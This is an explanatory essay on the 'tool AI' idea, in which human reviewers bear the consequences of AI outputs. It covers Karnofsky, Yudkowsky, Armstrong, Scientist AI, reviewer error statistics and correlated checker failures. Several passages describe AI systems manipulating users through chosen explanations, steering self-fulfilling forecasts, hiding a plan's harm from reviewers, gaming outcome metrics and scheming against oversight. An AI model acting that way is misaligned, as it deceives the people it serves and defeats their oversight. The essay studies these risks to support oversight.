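# Leaving the Consequences of AI Tool Outputs to Human Operators

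## What it means to leave the consequences to the operator

Many AI systems only return answers. A program marks a shadow on a scan, drafts a letter to a tenant or suggests a change to some code, and a person decides what to do with the result. Some designers see a safety principle in this arrangement. They argue that such a system needs no concern for what its answers lead to, because a person decides whether to act on each one and can reject those that are harmful. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio have each made proposals for advanced AI along these lines.

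A looser form of the idea is common in public debate. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), commentators have for some years called generative AI "a tool" and held that any harm depends on the user. In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) defends a more considered version, the "human-at-the-helm" view, in which people use AI for their own purposes and keep it firmly under their control. She argues that real agency requires forethought, intention and self-reflection, which machines currently lack. This argument about who should be in charge leaves open whether that person will notice when an answer is dangerous.

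### The systems and the people

A *tool AI*, also called non-agentic AI, returns information, predictions or plans and leaves every action to a person. An *agent* chooses and carries out actions itself to pursue a goal. Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed the literature in *Defining AI Agents* and found no standard definition of "agent". They note that OpenAI stresses independence ("systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf"), while Anthropic stresses that a language model directs its own process. Under either definition, the system gets something done without a person carrying it out.

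The word "tool" is also ambiguous, because programmers use it for the functions that an agent can call. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on controlling agents, sorts these functions into those that gather information, such as reading an email, and those that cause side effects, such as making a bank transfer. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) sorts them more finely, by whether they permit perception, reasoning or action. A system that can only gather information leaves every change in the world to a person, so it remains close to a tool AI. The distinction is not always clear, though. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) counts fetching information from a website as an action, and a query to an outside website can leak a patient's name.

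The *developer* builds and trains the system. The *deployer* is the organisation that puts it into use and decides how much time, training and authority the operator gets. The *operator* receives the output and decides whether to act on it. An operator whose job is mainly to approve or reject outputs is more naturally called a "reviewer". (OpenAI also named one of its agents Operator, which can cause confusion.) The *human check* is the step at which a person examines an output before it takes effect.

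Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, set out what each party controls. Developers shape what users can see, and when and how they see it. Deployers arrange training and breaks, and choose who does the checking. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that oversight should be a joint effort, but in practice it falls almost entirely on users. On-screen messages urge users to double-check for mistakes, but users mostly lack the means to do so. An operator can therefore fail at a check because of decisions the developer and deployer made long before the output appeared.

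### Duty of care

In everyday terms, a *duty of care* is the obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm to others. For example, someone who digs a hole in a pavement puts a barrier around it because somebody might fall in, even if they have no particular passer-by in mind. The classic legal statement is Lord Atkin's of 1932, which Hong Kong Polytechnic University's *Donoghue v Stevenson* reproduces. It says that a person must take reasonable care to avoid acts or omissions that they can foresee "would be likely to injure your neighbour". A neighbour is anyone whom the act affects so closely that the person ought to have had them in mind.

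Leaving the consequences to the operator means treating an AI's answer much like a hammer, which the carpenter is responsible for using with care. But a hammer supplies only force, while an AI tool often supplies part of the judgement, such as which drug or dose to give or which applicant to choose. Whoever makes a judgement is normally expected to take care over it. A hospital, for example, would expect a junior doctor who drafts an order to think about what the drug will do to the patient. If a tool drafts the order instead, that thinking is lost unless somebody else does it. When a tool takes no account of consequences, can the person who receives its output supply the missing care?

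### A drug order in four steps

Take an invented case. A woman comes to hospital with an infection. She already takes warfarin, a blood thinner, on the advice of a clinic elsewhere. The hospital's AI tool reads the doctor's notes and drafts an order for an antibiotic that strengthens the effect of warfarin. The doctor signs the order, a nurse gives the drug, and some days later the patient bleeds internally. (Many hospitals would have a pharmacist look at the order as well. The example leaves the pharmacist out to keep the chain short.)

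The order is only text when the tool produces it. The developer could easily have foreseen that some patients take drugs that interact, although it could not have foreseen this patient. CLIC's *Duty of care*, a Hong Kong guide to the law, explains that foresight in this ordinary sense doesn't require predicting the exact sequence of events, only harm to a class of people that includes the victim. The developer could have prevented the harm by building in a test for interactions, and the hospital could have prevented it by connecting the tool to the clinic's records or by not using the tool for patients on blood thinners. The tool's training data may well have included the fact that the two drugs interact, but its task was to produce the order that best fitted the notes, which didn't require it to use that fact.

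The doctor then reviews the draft. She is the first person to encounter the order and the patient together, and she can foresee the harm if she remembers both that the patient takes warfarin and that this antibiotic strengthens it. The warfarin may be mentioned in a letter on another screen, and she may have learned about the interaction years ago. If she connects the two, she can prevent the injury simply by declining to sign. The argument for tool AI relies heavily on this review because no other point in the chain combines so much knowledge with so easy a remedy. But the draft shows what the tool proposes without indicating what it left out. A doctor who reads it carefully can correctly conclude that the drug and dose are right for the infection and still miss the interaction.

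The nurse gives the drug, can still refuse to give it, and may hear the patient mention taking a blood thinner. But the order is signed, which is decent evidence that a doctor has thought about it. The doctor may have signed a little faster because a nurse would look at the order afterwards. Each has some reason to rely on the other, so both may fail to check for the interaction.

Once the patient is bleeding, anyone can see what went wrong. A blood test might reveal the problem earlier and limit the damage, but nobody can take back the doses already given. Unless somebody has built a way to report it, no news of the bleeding reaches the tool or its developer, and the next patient on warfarin gets the same draft. The doctor may not hear about the bleeding either if the patient goes to a different hospital.

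### The two errors of a check

The doctor in the example lets a harmful output through. The *miss rate* is the share of harmful outputs that the reviewer lets through. It does not include the opposite error, which is rejecting a good output.

A hypothetical example shows why the two need separate counts. Suppose the tool drafts 1,000 orders, of which 10 would harm the patient. One doctor signs them all unread. She is right about 990 orders, or 99 percent, but her miss rate is 100 percent. A second doctor sends back 8 of the 10 harmful orders and, out of caution, 50 of the good ones. Her miss rate is only 20 percent, but she is right about 948 orders, just under 95 percent. A hospital that scored its doctors on overall accuracy would rank the first doctor higher, even though she read none of the orders.

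Rejections also have consequences. Fifty of the second doctor's patients wait longer for an antibiotic they need, and the delay could be serious for a few of them. A reviewer therefore cannot meet the duty of care through strictness alone. The reviewer has to tell harmful outputs from good ones, and how many good outputs are worth rejecting to catch one more harmful one depends on the harm each mistake would cause.

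### Approving, watching and auditing

"Human oversight" can mean three activities. In the first, a person keeps the authority to decide by reviewing and approving each output or action before it takes effect. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) calls this "human in the loop". In the second, often called "human on the loop", the system acts while a person watches, ready to step in. In the third, a person audits the record afterwards. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military uses of AI, calls this "after-the-loop".

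The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* name the first two and add "human-in-command". datacraft's *Human oversight*, a short guide whose definitions follow the EU's model, describes this as overseeing the system and its implications, with the power to decide when and how to use it. In the hospital, the management that bought the tool mostly holds that power, which does not involve checking individual orders.

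One difference between approving and watching is what happens when the person does nothing. An order that the doctor ignores stays unsigned, and the patient gets no drug. But if the hospital sent the tool's orders straight to the ward and had a doctor follow them on a screen, an order she overlooked would still reach the patient. A doctor who signs without reading has in effect moved from the first arrangement to something worse than the second, even though the software is the same.

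An audit comes too late to help the patient who bled, but it can protect later patients. Its advantage over the other two forms is that the auditor knows how things turned out. A committee that reviews every case of bleeding from the past year may spot an interaction that no single doctor saw often enough to notice. Audits can also test the system's own account of its work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing an agent's summaries with the raw logs of what it did.

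Some arrangements, such as batch review, are harder to classify. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a synthesis by an international group of researchers, lists batch review among the forms of oversight. A doctor who goes through forty drafts at the end of a shift is approving them if the ward has waited for her approval, and auditing them if the patients have already had their drugs. Cases like this are behind the warning in *Principles into Practice* that many people who say "in the loop" never specify which loop they mean. The doctor is in the loop that produces signed orders, but not in the one where the developer decides what a draft will show, and quite possibly not in the one where the bleeding is discovered.

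### Products that are part tool and part agent

Engineers have long treated the step from tool to agent as a matter of degree. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice back to Sheridan and Verplank, who drew up a ten-level scale of automation for the remote control of undersea equipment. Feng and colleagues propose five levels for AI agents, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the operator level, the user does the planning, and the agent acts on its own suggestions only after the user approves them. At the approver level, the agent contacts the user only when it meets an obstacle, such as a missing password or a consequential action that needs approval. At the observer level, the user has only activity logs and an emergency off-switch.

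Their main claim is that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy, and can choose it separately from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent still has little autonomy if its developers make it consult the user before every action. The same model can therefore serve as a tool in one product and an agent in another.

Many current products fall in between. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) points to coding products, such as VS Code's Agent Mode and Cursor Agent, that their makers intend to run with a human in the loop. *AgentClick* (2026) describes software that has an agent draft emails, plans and code, show each proposal on a page in the user's browser, and wait for the user to edit or approve it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, OpenAI's Operator required the user's confirmation before actions with real-world consequences,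 had a "watch mode" that required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

A person who approves an agent's proposed step is in the same position as the doctor with the drafted order. They can accept, change or refuse something that has not happened yet, and they depend on the description of it for anything they cannot find out independently. The person has to make the same judgement whether an agent asks permission to send a reply to a client or a tool leaves the reply in the drafts folder. Evidence about how well people check in one case should therefore apply, at least roughly, to the other.

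Operators can also be left to judge the consequences of an agent's actions, but the workload is greater. Mitchell and colleagues argue that evaluating a document from a search engine is not comparable to keeping track of a multi-step plan while it runs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* goes further, stating that it becomes impossible for people to approve each action as agents take on longer chains of them. Someone who supervises an agent has more actions to review and less time for each, and some of the earlier actions have already taken effect.

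## The case for a tool that ignores consequences

Holden Karnofsky arrived at the argument for tool AI in 2011 while evaluating the Singularity Institute, a research group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. The institute mostly pictured such an AI as an agent and looked for ways to give it safe goals. Karnofsky thought that programmers could avoid much of the danger by leaving out the part of the program that acts. He published the criticism in 2012, and *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces it.

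Karnofsky based his idea of a tool on Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores each for distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. The program's task doesn't include getting the driver onto a particular road, so misleading the driver would serve no purpose. Karnofsky believed that almost all software works this way and that a far more capable system could too. He said that a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. The agent then takes that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the action's likely results and which other actions scored well.

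### Karnofsky's program, line by line

The most precise version of the idea is a program of a few lines in an email exchange between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

The first line, `construct_utility_function(process_user_input())`, turns the user's request into a scoring rule. For a route planner the rule might be "the fewer minutes, the better". Karnofsky imagined that the general version would understand a request about as well as a person does.

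The program then loops through `$all_possible_actions`, a fixed list. For each action, `prediction_function($action,$data)` uses a fixed set of data, too large for any person to process, to predict what would happen if somebody took that action. `utility_function($action_outcome)` scores the predicted outcome by the rule from the first line. If the score is the highest so far, the program keeps the action as `$leading_action`.

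The last line is `report($leading_action)`. It breaks the winning action into parts and shows what would happen at different times and under different assumptions, much as Google Maps draws a route. If a programmer replaced this line with one that carried out the action, the program would be an agent.

This tool spends most of the middle of its loop predicting consequences, and it scores each action by what would follow if somebody took it. It ignores the consequences of its own report, so it never scores a display by what the reader will do after seeing it. A program that did might favour a misleading display.

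Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, illustrates the appeal of this design with an AI asked to "prevent human suffering". The AI finds one plan to kill everyone and another to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent that ranks the killing first carries it out, whereas a tool shows both plans and people choose the cure. The request left out something important, and people could notice this from the list before anyone acted. Armstrong adds that even a list made up entirely of massacres would be useful, because the programmers would learn that the scoring rule was wrong and could correct it.

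Karnofsky told Tallinn that the system would be dangerous with a greedy or malicious user, but safe with a well-meaning one who accepted checks by other people. He also did not expect people to review everything forever. If the tool needed more data, for instance, it would at first only suggest how to collect it, and programmers could later drop particular review steps once those steps had proved reliable. But a record of approvals is good evidence of reliability only if the reviewers would have caught mistakes, since a reviewer who approves everything will produce a perfect record even for a tool that makes them.

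Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applied similar thinking to a whole economy in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to arrive as a large collection of services, each doing a task of limited scope and duration, with people guiding what the services are for and choosing among the options they offer. He argued that this oversight need not slow basic AI research, because people can supervise research without taking part in every step. He also wrote that a system can search for the advice that would work best if the client followed it, or for the advice the client is most likely to accept, and that only the second search rewards manipulation. He warned that competition might still favour services with more seductive messages.

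### Scientist AI and consequence invariance

Anyone can read Karnofsky's program and see that no line rewards persuasion. Developers now train neural networks instead, and they cannot tell whether training has left a goal in a network just by reading through it. LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, wants the training itself to produce a network that, like Karnofsky's program, has no goal of persuading anyone. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, February 2025) proposed the design, called Scientist AI. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains it for general readers, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes the formal argument.

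Fornasiere and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system). Karnofsky's tool has few affordances. Scientist AI also limits affordances, but its more unusual aim is high intelligence without goals.

Its core is a *predictor*, which takes a statement such as "this patient will bleed if she receives this drug" and returns a probability. Training pushes that probability towards the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability an ideal reasoner would assign after seeing all the data. In symbols, the target is P₀(y | x, D), where y is the statement, x is the context of the question, D is a fixed dataset and P₀ stands for the reasoner's beliefs before seeing the data. The developers also rewrite most of the data as records of who said what. For example, "The Earth is flat" becomes a record that a particular source claimed this in a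 particular year, so the predictor can learn from the claim without learning to repeat it.

Training has *consequence invariance* when the system gets no feedback about what its outputs cause in the world. The developers may penalise the predictor for departing from the target, but they may not reward it, or prefer one version of it to another, because of what happened when people used its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results and the subtler practice of releasing several versions and keeping the one that did best. If the developers later find out what an answer led to, they can add that outcome to the dataset for a future training run as one more fact to explain.

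A hypothetical case shows the purpose of the rule. Suppose the hospital with the drafting tool retrained it to reduce the number of bleeds in the hospital's records. The tool might learn to draft safer orders. It might also learn to recommend early discharge for patients on blood thinners, who would then bleed at home, where the hospital wouldn't record it. The training signal would reward both behaviours equally, even though nobody asked for the early discharges. Without that signal, training wouldn't push the tool towards either behaviour.

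Bengio and colleagues express the property as a symmetry. A swap σ exchanges the labels of possible futures that are indistinguishable on the evidence so far, everywhere those labels appear. Training is consequence-invariant only if its objective J gives the predictor Q the same score before and after the swap, so that J(Q) = J(σQ). If a predictor scored higher merely because it led to a preferred future, the swap would turn that advantage into a disadvantage and the two scores would differ.

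The paper's example is a number that moves one step left or right at a time, where the published forecast itself shifts the odds of the next step. A predictor with a hidden goal could steer the number to 10 by making steps to the right more likely below 10 and steps to the left more likely above it. A consequence-invariant predictor cannot do this, because it has to treat left and right as mirror images, so any pull towards 10 comes with an equal pull towards −10. The paper points out that a predictor that steers towards zero still passes the test, because zero is its own mirror image.

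The claim that this prevents hidden goals depends on dangerous predictors being rare. Bringing about a difficult harm would take many wrong answers that fit together, and few of the predictors that a random starting point can produce would give them. Training that carries no information about consequences does not directly favor those few. The paper's main theorem states that the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors found at any one level of training score before training begins, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. For example, if R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the risk would be at most one in a million. The authors argue that both numbers should be small, but they do not measure either, and they concede that outsiders would find it hard to test for consequence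 invariance by observing a system's answers. LawZero is still building the system that the argument describes.

### Forecasts that change the future

A predictor can influence the world simply because people read its answers. Suppose a published forecast of a 5 percent risk that a bank will fail keeps customers calm, and the risk stays at 5 percent. A forecast of 90 percent would start a run on the bank and raise the risk to 90 percent. Either forecast would be accurate once published, so accuracy alone gives no reason to choose between them, but the choice may decide whether the bank survives.

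Fornasiere and colleagues warn that a predictor will make systematic errors if it ignores its own influence, but may have an incentive to give self-fulfilling answers if it accounts for that influence. They propose asking only conditional questions during training, such as what the probability of an event would be if the predictor's answer were 5 percent, or if it were 90 percent. They call getting accurate answers to such questions "an open problem".

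Somebody must still decide which forecast to publish. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a rule could choose blindly, for example by taking the forecast that commits least about the future. If that means the forecast closer to even odds, the rule would select 90 percent, and publishing it would start the run. Bengio and colleagues give the decision to the *scaffold*, the ordinary software around the predictor, and allow it to choose the forecast with the lower predicted harm, as long as its criteria are explicit and people can audit them. The predictor can ignore what happens to the bank only because its designers have dealt with that question elsewhere.

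The guarantees also cover only the predictor. Bengio and colleagues state that their results do not rule out using it as a component of an agent, and they leave the safety of such agents, honest mistakes, and deliberate misuse to other work. Tallinn raised much the same problem in 2011. He imagined a short "master" program that repeatedly asks an oracle which data to send over the internet to remove oxygen from the atmosphere, and then sends that data. Karnofsky agreed that it would probably be easy to turn his tool into an agent this way.

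### What the tool ignores, and what people ignore

Saying that a tool ignores consequences can mean that nobody trained it to bring outcomes about, or that it does not assess outcomes when it produces an answer. People who defend the arrangement usually add that someone downstream will assess the outcomes. Any one of these claims can be true of a system without the others.

Scientist AI meets the claim about training, yet it can assess outcomes, because anyone can ask the predictor how likely a harm is. The design uses this ability as a guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, the predictor estimates the chance of a specified harm with and without the release. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm by a set threshold or more, the system withholds it. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p, so a rise in risk from 1 percent to 3 percent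 adds about 1.1. Bengio and colleagues describe the guardrail as sensitive to consequences, but they see no conflict with consequence invariance, because that principle only restricts what may shape the predictor during training.

The hospital's drafting tool differs because it never estimates the chance of a bleed. In LawZero's argument, the protection against hidden goals comes from the training, although some designers might present the missing estimate as part of what makes a tool safe. A tool that also answered questions about harm would keep the protection that comes from training and also warn the doctor.

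Such a warning could be wrong even if the predictor is honest. People also have to specify which harm the guardrail should look for, and Bengio and colleagues call this an important and very difficult question, which they do not resolve. Finally, their threshold assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which may not be true when a patient needs an antibiotic.

The tool cannot ensure that someone downstream will assess the consequences. That depends on how the deployer arranges the work. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a system in which an agent proposes a software patch, Scientist AI predicts the effects, and another layer of software compares the predictions with thresholds that people set in advance. People may weigh the consequences only when they choose the thresholds, and never see the patch. Fornasiere and colleagues write that the partiality of human scientists is "a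 condition of responsibility". They say they propose a disinterested machine because nobody yet knows whether AI can handle that responsibility, and they do not claim that indifference is a virtue in itself. Their design therefore still depends on people to exercise that responsibility.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, answered Karnofsky within weeks. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), he argues that "just make suggestions" sounds simple in English but is much harder to write as a program.

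One difficulty is that people cannot verify many useful answers. A planning system might predict that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, but no person can work out for themselves that the protein will fold as predicted. Similarly, the only justification for a move by the chess computer Deep Blue was a tree of billions of possible continuations.

Karnofsky's best reply, which he posted under Yudkowsky's article, is that people can experiment. They would ask the tool how its plan would affect whatever they care about, adjust the program until the plan looked safe, carry the plan out by other means, and repeat the process until they had reason to trust the results. Experimenting works well for the protein, since a laboratory can make it and test it on cells without understanding why it works, but much less well for a plan that people can try only once.

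Yudkowsky also worried that a system might choose explanations for their effect on the user. In an example he borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system replies that death is certain and close. The patient commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost. A system that scored its answers by their results could rate this one a success. Karnofsky replied that the display should run on a fixed procedure that doesn't maximise anything, as the map in Google Maps does. That removes the incentive to choose explanations for their effect, and amounts to the distinction Drexler later drew between good advice and acceptable advice.

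It leaves the problem of what to display. Yudkowsky gave the example of a plan that frees a lot of computer storage by deleting everyone's music. Every plan has countless effects, so a complete list would be useless, and a short list has to reflect what people care about. The drafted antibiotic order, which left out the warfarin, had the same defect. Armstrong concluded that the ability to summarise is "nearly the entirety of the problem". He pointed out that people can't solve this problem by picking the best of several summaries, because they don't know what plan the summaries describe.

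Karnofsky thought that software developers solve such problems routinely. Google Maps does not find a route the way its users would, but they still understand the result. Yudkowsky answered that Google Maps is a very simple case, and that it would be much harder to explain the suggestions of the film recommender that won the Netflix Prize, a blend of 107 algorithms. Karnofsky suspected that its builders had good ways of seeing why it recommended a film, and neither pursued the point further. Language models have since made one part of this easier, because a user can ask about a plan's effects in ordinary words and get a fluent answer. A fluent answer is not necessarily faithful, though, and developers commonly train these models on human approval, the kind of influence that Karnofsky's fixed display was meant to exclude.

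Yudkowsky's last point was that nobody had said precisely what people gain, or how much, when a human approves an AI's suggestion. He had tried to do so himself, and admitted that he had made little progress. Armstrong gives part of an answer with the example of a plan that begins by killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude. People would stop following it after a death or two, if they started at all. Human approval therefore filters out plans whose harm shows early, but not plans that look attractive until it is too late to stop. Armstrong judged a superintelligent tool slightly safer than an agent, "but not by much". He worried about a system that could find plans that hide their harm this way on purpose. An ordinary tool does not search for ways past its reviewer, but its mistakes can still be hard to see.

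### Five conditions on the reviewer

Karnofsky assumed a reviewer with good intentions. To recognise a harmful output and stop it, the reviewer also needs attention, independent judgement, competence, time and the power to intervene. A serious shortfall in any one of these can let the harm through.

*Attention* means the reviewer examines each output with the particular case in mind. The doctor has to read the five-hundredth draft as closely as the first, because nothing marks a dangerous draft in advance.

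*Independent judgement* means that the reviewer could reach a different conclusion from the tool. If the doctor assumes the order is right because the tool usually is, she adds nothing to the tool's answer. Care alone does not make a reviewer's judgement independent. In one of Armstrong's examples, the tool summarises a plan to kill everyone as "cure all humans", and a person who sees only the summary will approve it however closely they read. The reviewer needs a source of information other than the tool, such as the letter from the warfarin clinic.

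*Competence* means knowing enough to recognise the harm. Yudkowsky's protein is an extreme case because no human knows enough. More often somebody does, but the reviewer may not. A doctor may be expert in infections and still not know that this antibiotic strengthens the effect of warfarin.

The reviewer also needs enough *time* to do all this before the action takes effect, including time to open the clinic's letter, look up an interaction and sometimes ask a colleague. Tallinn foresaw in 2011 that rival groups would face pressure to cut the time their systems spent waiting for a person.

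*Power to stop the action* requires the authority to refuse and a practical way to do so while refusing still helps. A doctor who signs off on drafts but must justify every rejection to her manager has less of this power than she appears to. She also needs an alternative to the draft, because a patient with a serious infection cannot safely go without treatment.

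## How much error a human check can remove

If a tool produces N outputs, a share p of them is harmful, and the reviewer misses a share m of the harmful ones, then N × p × m harmful outputs pass the check. More get through when the reviewer is short of attention, independent judgement, competence, time or power.

In an invented example, a group of hospitals uses a tool that drafts 10,000 orders a day, of which 1 percent, or 100, would harm the patient. If doctors spend three minutes on each order, the review takes 500 hours a day, a full day's work for about 63 doctors. If they miss 20 percent of the harmful orders, 20 reach patients. If the group assigns only ten doctors, each has 29 seconds per order. If the hurry raises the miss rate to 60 percent, 60 harmful orders reach patients. The 60 percent is an assumption, because the formula doesn't predict how much the miss rate rises when doctors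 have less time per order.

Because the three quantities multiply, halving the tool's harmful errors protects patients as much as halving the share that reviewers miss. This holds only if the miss rate stays the same as errors become rarer, and it may not, because people tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare (the *prevalence effect*). If the group expands to 100,000 orders a day, 200 harmful orders get through each day instead of 20, even if it hires enough doctors to keep the miss rate at 20 percent.

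### Spotting harm and being ready to reject

A reviewer's miss rate depends on how well they can tell harmful outputs from good ones and how readily they approve. *Signal detection theory*, which comes from the study of perception, measures these two things separately. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed using it to study people who oversee AI.

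The theory assumes that each output gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Harmful outputs give more of it on average, but the two groups overlap, so the reviewer has to pick a threshold and reject everything above it. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is how far apart the two groups are. The *criterion*, c, is where the reviewer puts the threshold. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the usual formulas:

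d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of harmful outputs that a reviewer rejects, and F is the share of good outputs they reject. Z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. A higher c means the reviewer needs more evidence before rejecting an output.

Suppose the doctors with three minutes per order reject 80 percent of the harmful orders and 2 percent of the good ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.9. The doctors with 29 seconds reject 40 percent of the harmful orders and the same 2 percent of the good ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. The hurried doctors could catch 80 percent of the harmful orders by becoming stricter, but at their lower sensitivity they would also reject about 17 percent of the good orders, or nearly 1,700 a day instead of about 200.

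A deployer can raise sensitivity without replacing the reviewer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) says that the signs of a problem have to be accessible, observable and timely for the person monitoring for them. The doctor in the warfarin case would be more likely to notice the interaction if the clinic's letter appeared beside the draft.

The threshold at which people say yes can change without changing their overall accuracy. Benk and Miller gave 290 people word puzzles and asked them to decide whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some received recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70 percent of the time. The recommendations did not significantly change overall accuracy or sensitivity, but people who received them needed less evidence before they said the theme was there. People who used the AI to explore the evidence, but got no recommendation, kept roughly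 the same threshold as people who had no AI. Knowing more about the task improved sensitivity but did not affect the threshold. The participants were members of the public solving puzzles, so doctors may behave differently.

### The value of an approval

The nurse who receives a signed order wants to know how likely it is to be harmful. If a is the share of good outputs that the reviewer approves, the answer is:

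P(harmful, given approval) = pm / [pm + (1 − p)a]

Before any review, an order has a 1 percent chance of being harmful. Suppose the doctors approve 98 percent of the good orders, or 9,702 of the 9,900. With a 20 percent miss rate they also approve 20 harmful ones, so an approved order has about a 0.2 percent chance of being harmful. With a 60 percent miss rate they approve 60 harmful ones, and the chance rises to about 0.6 percent. If a doctor signs everything unread, the miss rate m and the approval rate for good orders a are both 1, so the chance stays at 1 percent and her signature carries no information about the order.

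The nurse would find it hard to learn from experience whether the doctors signing the orders are careful or hurried. Over 100 approved orders, she would have about an 81 percent chance of seeing no harmful order if the doctors were careful, and a 54 percent chance if they were hurried. The difference matters a great deal across 10,000 orders a day, but one person on one ward could easily miss it.

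### Why a second check adds less than it seems

The hospitals could have a second doctor review every order. If each doctor misses 20 percent of harmful orders and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same order only 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). The second review would add 500 hours of work a day and cut the number of harmful orders that get through from 20 to 4.

But suppose half of each doctor's misses have a shared cause. Of the 100 harmful orders, 10 conflict with a drug that only an outside clinic has on record, so neither doctor can see the problem. Each doctor also misses 10 of the other 90 for unrelated reasons, and by chance they both miss about one of these. About 11 harmful orders now get through. A third doctor would reduce that to just over 10, but adding more doctors who look at the same screen would never reduce it below 10.

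THERP, a 1983 method that engineers use to estimate human error in nuclear plants, addresses this problem. It puts the chance that a person fails at a task after an earlier failure at a + (1 − a)k. Here k is the person's ordinary failure rate, and a now stands for the degree of dependence, from 0 if the failures are unrelated to 1 if the second always follows the first. The method's "high" level of dependence sets a at 0.5. The second doctor would then have a 60 percent chance of missing an order that the first missed, and 12 of the 100 harmful orders would get through. At the "low" level, where a is 0.05, about 5 would get through.

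The choice of level therefore matters a lot. In *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, Yang and Park (2026) point out that the handbook's values never had a documented basis. They estimated dependence from the errors of students running a simulated reactor and got figures from about 20 to 100 percent for eight pairs of actions. Each figure relies on only one or two occasions when both actions failed, and the same student performed both. The results are a reason to doubt the handbook's low values, but we can't use them to estimate the dependence between two doctors.

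Why the first person failed also matters. Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, a paper on a related method, distinguish slips from mistaken beliefs about the situation. An operator who understands the situation but presses the wrong button is no more likely to make another error, but one who has misunderstood it will probably keep making errors until new information changes their mind. Whaley and Kelly doubt that a long delay or a different crew guarantees independence, since a whole organisation can share a belief. On their account, a pharmacist who opens the clinic's records would be a better check than another doctor who reads the same draft after a colleague has signed it.

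The hospitals might prefer to use another AI as the extra reviewer, since it would cost far less than 500 hours of doctors' time. But language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both got a benchmark question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. According to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites earlier work that puts the figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

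A different model may still catch errors that the first one misses. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts that one model had written. Two reviews by that model found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by it and one by a different model found 56.7 percent, still missing more than four in ten. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The study is a preprint by a single author, who could not verify some of the records, so it is weak evidence either way.

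### When every output comes from one model

Harmful outputs can share a cause as well. If one model drafts all the orders, a day's 100 harmful orders may all contain the same error, which a doctor will either recognise in every order or miss in every order. A miss rate of 20 percent could then mean that 20 harmful orders get through every day, or that none do for four days and all 100 do on the fifth. The average is the same, but a hospital that inspected the check on one of the first four days would conclude that it was perfect.

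Barrett and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Google DeepMind had published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, claiming that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued in part that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need the same rare skill at concealment.

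Barrett and colleagues object that an AI differs from an employee in ways that matter for oversight. Many copies run on the same weights (the numbers that training sets), so they can all fail in the same way, and the misses then come in clusters. Together the copies may also produce more than people can realistically review, which in the formula means that N grows faster than the hours available for checking. Barrett and colleagues also argue that the safety case never specifies who reviews what, with what authority or how quickly, and so gives no reason to assume that the oversight is good enough. They did not measure how well anyone at DeepMind checks outputs. DeepMind had itself listed several of their doubts.

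They also give examples of how much damage one approved change can do. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Neither case involved deception. Under N × p × m, each would count as a single harmful output, the same as a typing error in a letter. A deployer therefore also needs to know how bad the worst outputs could be.

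### Whether people and AI do better together

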